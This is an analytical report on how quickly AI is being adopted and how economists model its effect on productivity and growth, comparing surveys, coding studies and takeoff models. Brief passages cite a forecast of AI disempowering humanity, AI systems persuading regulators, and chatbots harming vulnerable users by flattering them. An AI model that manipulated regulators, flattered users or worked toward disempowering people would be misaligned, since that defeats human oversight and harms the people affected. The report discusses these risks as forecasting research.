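The freelance market has changed but not collapsed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a joint study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work.

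### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use range from 16 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, depending on who is asked and what counts as use. The lowest figures for businesses come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the Bureau's rate for all businesses, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) breaks it down by business size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with those from the consulting firm McKinsey and from Ramp, a company that can see what its business customers pay for. The polling company Gallup surveys employees.

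| Source | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 (Kent Applied) | A business that used AI in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, October 2026 (Willison) | The same, among firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% |
| Ramp, September 2026 (Benaich) | A business in Ramp's sample that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published in early 2026 | A firm whose senior executive reports that it uses AI | 69% |
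| McKinsey, mid-2026 (Benaich) | A respondent whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | An employee who uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | An employee who uses AI at work every day | 16% |

Much of the difference between the business surveys comes from firm size. Most businesses are very small, and the Census count gives a shop with three staff the same weight as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

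Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said they did. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the rate rose to about 18 per cent. Joining the two series would give the false impression that use nearly doubled in a few weeks.

Some employees have also started using AI before their employers have adopted it. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that in February 2026 half of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 41 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. Many people use it rarely, however, and the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged 1.5 hours a week.

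AI revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Over roughly the same year, the share of employees using AI daily rose from 10 to 16 per cent. Anthropic may have taken some business from rivals, but much of its growth probably came from heavier use by existing customers. At one software company, average spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Such growth may be one reason forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2025.

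Businesses have forecast their own use of AI fairly well. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares how many firms expected to use AI within six months with how many did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it by the second quarter of 2026. These forecasts looked only six months ahead, and individual firms' errors can cancel out in the total.

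### The comparison with computers and the internet

The most quoted evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast is the finding by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years, and the personal computer after three. After changing their method, the economists put the figure for generative AI at 54.6 per cent in August 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts it at 62 per cent in May 2026.

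Occasionally using a free service is a smaller commitment than buying a computer. IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT in a minute. Only a quarter of generative AI users, or about 16 per cent of adults, use it every day. That is below the 20 per cent for personal computers, though that figure also includes some occasional users.

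The objection means that the share of people who have tried AI is a poor guide to its economic effect. AI has still spread quickly, partly because people already had the devices and connections they needed.

The choice of starting date also affects the comparison. Adoption of personal computers is measured from 1981, although people could buy one in 1977, and an earlier start would make their adoption look even slower. But AI adoption is measured from the release of ChatGPT, and companies were already selling access to language models before then.

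### Why gains shrink between a task and a product

Programmers were among the first heavy users of AI, and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

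| Stage of production | Amount after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the gap because agents that work alone add commits but can't publish releases. Excluding those agents, commits still rose by about 140 per cent.

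Gains shrink because a finished product needs several kinds of work, and AI speeds up some much more than others. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it is ready. If these steps take as long as before, unfinished code accumulates.

How much the gains shrink depends on how easily more code can make up for less human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two must be used in fixed proportions and high if one can easily replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If AI-assisted work and human work count equally at some stage, that figure implies

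output = [½ × (AI-assisted work)⁻³ + ½ × (human work)⁻³]^(−1/3)

If AI-assisted work rises to 2.8 times its old level and human work stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. An unlimited amount of AI-assisted work would raise output by only 26 per cent. Further gains would have to come from speeding up the human work.

Software use may also grow less than the number of releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

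The estimates may be somewhat too high. When developers adopted Docker, a popular tool that does not use AI, their commits also rose by 23 per cent, and the increase lasted. Docker may have made them more productive, but people may also adopt new tools when they are about to do more work.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 of these a month, up from 21.2 before the order. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues attribute a rise of 46 per cent to the developers' own use of AI.

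The number of pull requests rose faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is some evidence that quality did not fall, but damage from careless review could take longer to appear. He and colleagues could not measure how much the extra code was worth.

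This company is probably close to a best case, because it sells software and did not limit spending on AI. Even there, the gains depended on where and how people used the tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was about 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. Old code seems to have slowed AI's effect on output, much as old factory buildings slowed the gains from electric motors.

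AI companies have the same problem with human attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more code and closed more sales, but even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Outside work, people may spend the time AI saves them on leisure. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) found in American browsing records from 2021 to 2024 that adopting generative AI increased leisure browsing at home but left time on productive tasks unchanged. If people finish their chores sooner and spend the extra time watching videos, they may be better off, but measured output does not rise.

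### Building AI and using it

American output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to the average since the Second World War.

An effect from AI could be hidden in that figure. Bick and colleagues estimated that workers were saving 2.0 per cent of all work hours by the end of 2025. If every saved hour had produced as much as an ordinary hour, AI would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the three years after ChatGPT's release. If workers had used only a third of the saved time productively, it would have added about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

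Building AI affects the economy separately from using it. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The amount is small compared with the spending because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $10 million on a data centre and $7 million of that goes on foreign chips, GDP rises directly by only $3 million. Furman puts the total at about 0.6 per cent with the effect of the accompanying stock market boom included. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

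Building data centres raises GDP immediately, even if nobody ever uses them, but the boost ends when construction slows. Gains from using AI can continue for as long as people use it. A forecaster who predicted that AI would raise growth in 2026 could therefore be right because of construction but wrong about how AI would affect the businesses that use it.

Most firms report that AI has had no effect on their employment. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7 per cent reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

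Studies of young workers conflict more. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number of employees has not clearly fallen.

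Studies from Canada and Denmark give less reason to blame AI. According to Head Topics (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects on either larger than 2 per cent.

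These results may be less contradictory than they seem. The American and French studies compare exposed jobs with other jobs, so they also measure the effects of anything else that has hurt exposed jobs since 2022, such as higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. The Danish study avoids much of that problem by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. But it could miss people firms never hired, because they have no job where they could use AI. A fall in hiring can also take years to show up in total employment, as the French figures suggest.

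Junior posts now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, a pattern that worries young workers. But Anthropic is an extreme case, and a company's junior share can fall because it hires more senior staff, even if it hires as many beginners as before.

### The speed of each step

For AI models, the gap between capability and availability is very short. An AI company can offer a new model to existing customers at once, while a driverless taxi company needs cars and depots in each new city. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale, though the company sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. In Japan's eighth survey, the shortest delay experts expected between a working technology and its availability was 3.5 years.

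The speed of AI adoption depends on how it is measured. The table shows how long each measure would take to rise from 10 to 90 per cent if everyone eventually adopted AI, estimated by applying the logistic curve used for hybrid corn to recent growth. Economists used the shares of work hours to check the expert panel's forecast.

| Measure | Recorded growth | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | Full adoption | About 4 |
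| Employees using AI daily (Gallup) | 10% to 16%, August 2025 to August 2026 | About 8 |
| Businesses using AI (Census Bureau) | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to autumn 2026 | About 9 |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% to 6.3%, late 2024 to spring 2026 | About 15 |
| Electric motors in American factories | 25% to 78%, 1909 to 1929 | About 37 |

People have started trying AI very quickly by historical standards, and regular use at work is also spreading fast. The share of work hours that involve AI is growing more slowly. It is the closest equivalent to electric motors' share of factory power, because it measures how much of the work involves the technology. All three AI estimates are rough, because they extrapolate from less than two years of survey data and early growth does not show where adoption will level off.

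AI's effect on output looks ordinary so far. Electricity and computers also spread for years before productivity growth rose, and the productivity J-curve is a reason to expect such a delay. But four years after ChatGPT's release, productivity figures would look much the same whether or not a surge was coming.

The data on effects are also older than the data on capability. The code records from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and the executives answered their survey by early 2026, before the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8 to 41.3 per cent. Neither study therefore covers the newest agents' effect on a firm's output. The executives forecast that AI will raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent over three years, and researchers can score that forecast in 2029. The predicted gain is less than half a percentage point a year, so even if the executives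 are right, it may be hard to see in national statistics.

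## From AI capability to economic impact: models and disputes

The data can't yet show whether AI will eventually raise growth a lot or hardly at all, so economists and AI researchers rely on models. As Karger and colleagues point out, any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how it will spread. Modellers treat the spread in very different ways, and some leave most of it out.

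### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low estimate. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, he concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain from a cost saving equals the saving multiplied by the affected share of the economy. If AI makes 5 per cent of the economy's work 10 per cent cheaper, for example, productivity rises by 0.5 per cent.

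Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write his calculation as the product of four factors:

exposed tasks × share of those where AI pays × saving in labour cost × labour's share of value

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent

The last two factors give an average cost saving of about 15 per cent, while the published figure of 0.66 per cent implies just over 14 per cent. Aghion and Bunel substitute their own values for three of the factors. The last column of the table shows the ten-year gain if only one factor changes from Acemoglu's value to theirs.

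| Factor | Kind | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could speed up considerably, as a share of GDP | Capability | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | Adoption | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour cost | Capability | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of value | Neither | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |

Changing all three gives 6.8 per cent over ten years, or about 0.68 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's similar-looking figure of 0.66 per cent covers the whole decade, so the two estimates differ about tenfold.

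Most of the difference between Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Acemoglu's comes from capability. Multiplied together, Aghion and Bunel's two capability factors, exposure and cost saving, are about 4.5 times Acemoglu's, and their adoption factor is about 2.2 times his. But their exposure figure of 60 per cent comes from research on the abilities that jobs require, while Acemoglu's comes from research on individual tasks. Their figure is also a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to a share of GDP. Their higher cost saving includes an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu left out because the task was too narrow.

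The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms would profit from automating that share of suitable visual tasks at current costs. Acemoglu applied the figure to AI in general over a ten-year period, although computing keeps getting cheaper. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the profitable share would reach about 50 per cent after ten years if computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halve every year.

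Even this factor measures adoption only if firms use AI wherever it is profitable. But factory owners kept their old shafts and belts for decades after electric motors had become worthwhile in new buildings. In *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) instead use likely adoption rates and estimate a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 per cent may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. But his figures for exposure and savings now look too low, because they date from before AI agents could complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects. Whether his estimate of the total gain is also too low depends on how much of that ability firms use.

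### Models in which AI also does research

Acemoglu's formula can't represent AI that replaces workers altogether or speeds up invention. With the first three factors at 100 per cent, it gives a gain of only 57 per cent in ten years, or 4.6 per cent a year. The approximation works only for small changes, so this figure isn't a real ceiling.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI that can do most or all human work would cause "explosive growth". They define this as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. Measuring from the peak excludes recoveries from disasters.

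Companies can use their profits to build machines but not people, so the supply of workers limits growth. If AI can do the work, companies can build workers too. Some of these AI workers do research, better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. In a standard growth model, this makes growth accelerate if

β + r > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers increase by 1 per cent, and r is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort increases by 1 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the United States, so β has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If doubling machines and AI workers doubled output, β would be 1 and growth would accelerate. Shortages of land or energy would lower β.

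They also calculate that AI could cause explosive growth without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimated that computing power equal to a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Growth would then exceed 30 per cent a year if the world invested about a fifth of its output. But some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, and the world would then have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. They left out the cost of robots, which would raise the investment needed, though cheaper chips would lower it.

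Adoption hardly appears in these calculations. Erdil and Besiroglu tested a delay of a few years between investment and results, and found that it reduced growth only slightly. But that delay represents the time needed to build AI workers, not the further time a hospital or bank would need to decide what to let them do.

### The limit set by tasks that stay slow

If AI can do only some tasks, the remaining ones hold back output. Suppose people still have to do a share *f* of all tasks, and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest. The gain depends on how easily one task can replace another (σ, the elasticity of substitution). In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output rises by a factor of

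(1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

This assumes that everyone whose task AI takes over moves to one of the remaining tasks. If nobody moved, the factor would be (1 ÷ f)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

| Tasks left to people | Elasticity | Output if workers move | Output if nobody moves | Longest rollout that still averages 30% growth, if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/2 | 100 times | 10 times | 18 years |
| 25% | 1/2 | 16 times | 4 times | 11 years |
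| 25% | 1/3 | 8 times | 2 times | 8 years |
| 50% | 1/4 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 3.5 years |

The rise in output therefore depends heavily on retraining and hiring, which are part of how an economy adjusts to AI and have little to do with AI's capabilities. The growth rate depends just as much on how long the rise takes. An eightfold rise in output averages 30 per cent a year over eight years but only 7 per cent over thirty, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country.

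Erdil and Besiroglu accept that slow automation could prevent explosive growth. Even a ten-thousandfold rise in output would average only 12 per cent a year if it took 80 years. They think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition, because computing power and algorithms improve quickly, and that growth would be fastest near the end, when AI removed the last bottlenecks. But their estimate covers only the time AI needs to become able to do the tasks, not delays in adopting it in courts, hospitals or personnel departments.

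### Deployment delay in takeoff models

Tom Davidson built a model of AI "takeoff", which he measures as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The median in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy is about three years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

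These are forecasts of capability. AI counts as able to do a task "readily" if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year of prioritising them, even if they haven't made them. Davidson lists the lag between developing and deploying AI among the factors his model omits.

Adoption still affects his results, but only within the AI industry. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the work, and about five if AI helps with research and raises output and investment as it improves. If AI companies were slow to use their own systems, AI would become capable later and spread later.

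In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson guesses that it would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20 per cent of economic tasks to using it in more than 95 per cent. He expects workers and organisations to resist replacement, and people to be cautious about handing over decisions even to AI that has proved safe. But he says the delay could be much shorter if companies keep their best systems for research and then release far more capable ones all at once. Those systems might also be good at persuading regulators to approve them.

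*GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, connects investment in computing to automation, automation to output, and output back to investment. Users can change the amount of computing needed to automate every task and see how growth responds. The delay in this model comes from construction, because building chip factories and other capital faster costs disproportionately more. The modellers left out rules that might keep AI out of jobs such as judge or lawyer. They also assume that displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again.

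Other omissions could make the results too low. For example, AI in *GATE* improves chips and AI software but does not speed up research in other fields. The model has a single planner who makes every investment decision for the benefit of a representative consumer. This makes the calculation manageable but leaves out the hesitant managers, rival firms and sunk costs that delayed earlier technologies.

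Forecasters can't get the adoption lag from any of these growth or takeoff models. They have to estimate it from history or judgement, and people disagree about how much we can learn about AI from history.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, individual adoption and wider diffusion, which may require new company structures, norms and laws. Different factors limit the speed of each. For example, a model can do well on tests without being reliable enough for a product, and a reliable product may still need a change in the law.

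Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to stop improving, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they argue that better AI cannot remove most barriers to its use, because those barriers lie outside the AI. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Better software would not by itself reform the institutions that have to replace that technology.

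They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 forecast the years to 2026. They write that his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. His record clearly fits the pattern commentators see in older forecasts, but he is only one forecaster. The AI Digest forecasters showed a different pattern, predicting benchmarks fairly well but greatly underestimating revenue.

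According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also supported their case by noting that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. That share has since risen to about 6 per cent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that diffusion is slow where safety matters and that test scores can mislead, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

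Opponents have three main reasons to expect shorter lags. One is that AI runs on devices people already own, so new models are available at once. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people don't always use what is available. They point out that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a small product change can also remove a barrier very quickly.

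Another argument is that AI can do some of the work of adopting it, such as connecting old databases or training staff. The best evidence is the software company that gave AI much of its code review when human reviewers could not keep up. But that company could change its own rules, while a hospital would still be bound by the law on who is responsible for a diagnosis, however much programming AI did for it.

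The most important argument is that if AI could do a whole job, a firm could treat it like a remote employee, with an account, a manager and a list of tasks, without redesigning anything. Davidson notes that automating part of a job is hard because its tasks are entangled, and that firms usually need decades to reorganise around partial automation. If AI could do entire jobs a few years after it could do a fifth of the tasks, firms might skip partial automation.

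Electrification is a weaker guide to this case. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with a motor saved little except fuel, which was a tiny part of their costs. Labour receives more than half of the value in the work Acemoglu considered, so replacing workers without any redesign could save far more. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that employers also need someone to blame, insure and supervise. This need would slow adoption in medicine and law more than in software or marketing. The argument is hypothetical for now, because the models Epoch AI tested on its own work still fell short of an employee.

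The two sides also disagree about regulation. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold back such a profitable technology for decades. They point to England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting some machines. Workers, machines and blueprints still left the country illegally from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans. That case shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about rules on a country's own hospitals and courts, which are easier to enforce.

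History can't settle how long the lag will be, partly because people count from different starting dates. Aghion and Bunel note that machine learning has been gaining prominence since the 1990s, so a thirty-year lag like electricity's would bring the gains in the 2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in the 2050s. Evidence about AI use in particular industries would be more helpful. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. That position is consistent, but it means that only data on adoption and effects can test the thesis.

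### Impact without wide adoption

Some important effects require only a few users. An AI company can use a model for its own research as soon as the model is good enough, without waiting for other firms to adopt it, and Davidson expects little delay in that case.

AI companies are planning to automate AI research. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Either system could speed up OpenAI's own research even if no customers used it.

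Davidson guessed that automating just 40 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. But experiments also need computing power, which may limit progress however many AI agents are available.

Faster AI research would bring forward the date at which AI could do most jobs, but output would not rise much until other firms adopted the resulting systems. Control over the technology could shift sooner, because one company or country might gain a large lead while the economy still looked normal. Davidson estimated about a 15 per cent chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before its economic impact reached $3 trillion a year, which he equated with automating about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. He called the 15 per cent figure especially uncertain.

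Military use also requires few adopters, since a single government can order a system for its armed forces. Adoption isn't always quick, because armies often wait for a war before they buy. Severe misuse faces even fewer obstacles. A criminal group doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, though it may need materials, skills or access that AI can't supply.

Forecasts of misuse have failed too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections has not happened, and that most observers were surprised when some chatbots harmed vulnerable users by flattering them. Still, slow adoption by ordinary firms is no reason to expect misuse or automated AI research to come late.

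### Adding a lag to a capability date

A forecaster can estimate when a capability will affect the economy by adding a distribution of lags to the capability's possible dates. In this invented example, AI becomes able to do most jobs in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 or 2065, and the economic effect follows 5, 10, 15, 25 or 40 years later. Each date and each lag has a 20 per cent chance. If the lag doesn't depend on the date, all 25 combinations are equally likely.

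The lag may shrink as AI keeps improving and helps with its own adoption. Suppose that the pace of adoption grows continuously at 10 per cent a year after the capability arrives. A lag that would have lasted *L* years then lasts

ln(1 + 0.1 × L) ÷ 0.1

years. This shortens a lag of 5 years to about 4, but a lag of 40 years to about 16. The last row of the table returns to the original lags and adds a 30 per cent chance that the impact never comes, perhaps because governments permanently forbid the necessary uses.

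| What the dates describe | Chance by 2050 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 2030 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Impact, independent lag | 32% | 2040 | 2060 | 2090 |
| Impact, shrinking lag | 48% | 2039 | 2051 | 2074 |
| Impact, independent lag, 30% chance of never | 22% | 2045 | 2075 | Never |

An independent lag with a median of 15 years moves the median date by 20 years, from 2040 to 2060. Adding the medians gives the wrong answer because both distributions have long right tails. The lag also widens the range between the 10th and 90th percentile dates from 35 years to 50. A shrinking lag has little effect on the earliest dates but removes many of the latest ones.

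With a 30 per cent chance of no impact, the median is 2075. A forecaster who counted only the cases in which the impact happens would still give a median of 2060. If the chance of no impact were above 50 per cent, there would be no median date.

Treating the capability date and the lag as independent is a strong assumption. Rapid progress might bring both an early capability date and a short lag. If earlier dates always came with shorter lags, the impact could come anywhere from 2035 to 2105. But if capability arrived late, firms might have spent decades preparing with weaker AI, which would shorten the lag. If later dates always came with shorter lags, the impact would come between 2055 and 2070. Weaker AI might even bring the impact before the capability, which would make the lag negative.

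### Wording and reading forecasts of impact

A forecast of impact needs to specify a measure, a threshold and a place. "World output will exceed its previous peak by more than 30 per cent in a single year before 2100" does all three, unlike "AI will transform the economy". The forecast should also say whether AI must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it.

Forecasters should give the capability date, the lag and the chance of no impact separately, so that readers can replace the part they disagree with. Someone who accepted the capability dates in the example but expected shrinking lags would change the median from 2060 to 2051.

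A forecast's conditions are easy to get wrong when repeating it. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth would happen this century. Karger and colleagues summarise this as even odds of explosive growth *if* AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. If the chance of such AI is 70 per cent, the original wording implies a 71 per cent chance of explosive growth once the AI exists (0.50 ÷ 0.70), while the summary implies only a 35 per cent chance overall (0.50 × 0.70).

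News about AI's abilities should first change the forecast of the capability date. If AI became able in 2030 to do most jobs, the median impact date in the example with independent lags would move from 2060 to 2045, but the possible dates would still run from 2035 to 2070. Narrowing that range would require evidence about the lag, such as how many hours people use AI at work, how quickly hospitals approve it and whether firms that adopt it produce more.

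The right lag also depends on which effect matters to the reader. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue needs the lag for the whole economy. An agency preparing for misuse, or for AI research that runs with little human help, should assume little or no lag after the capability date.
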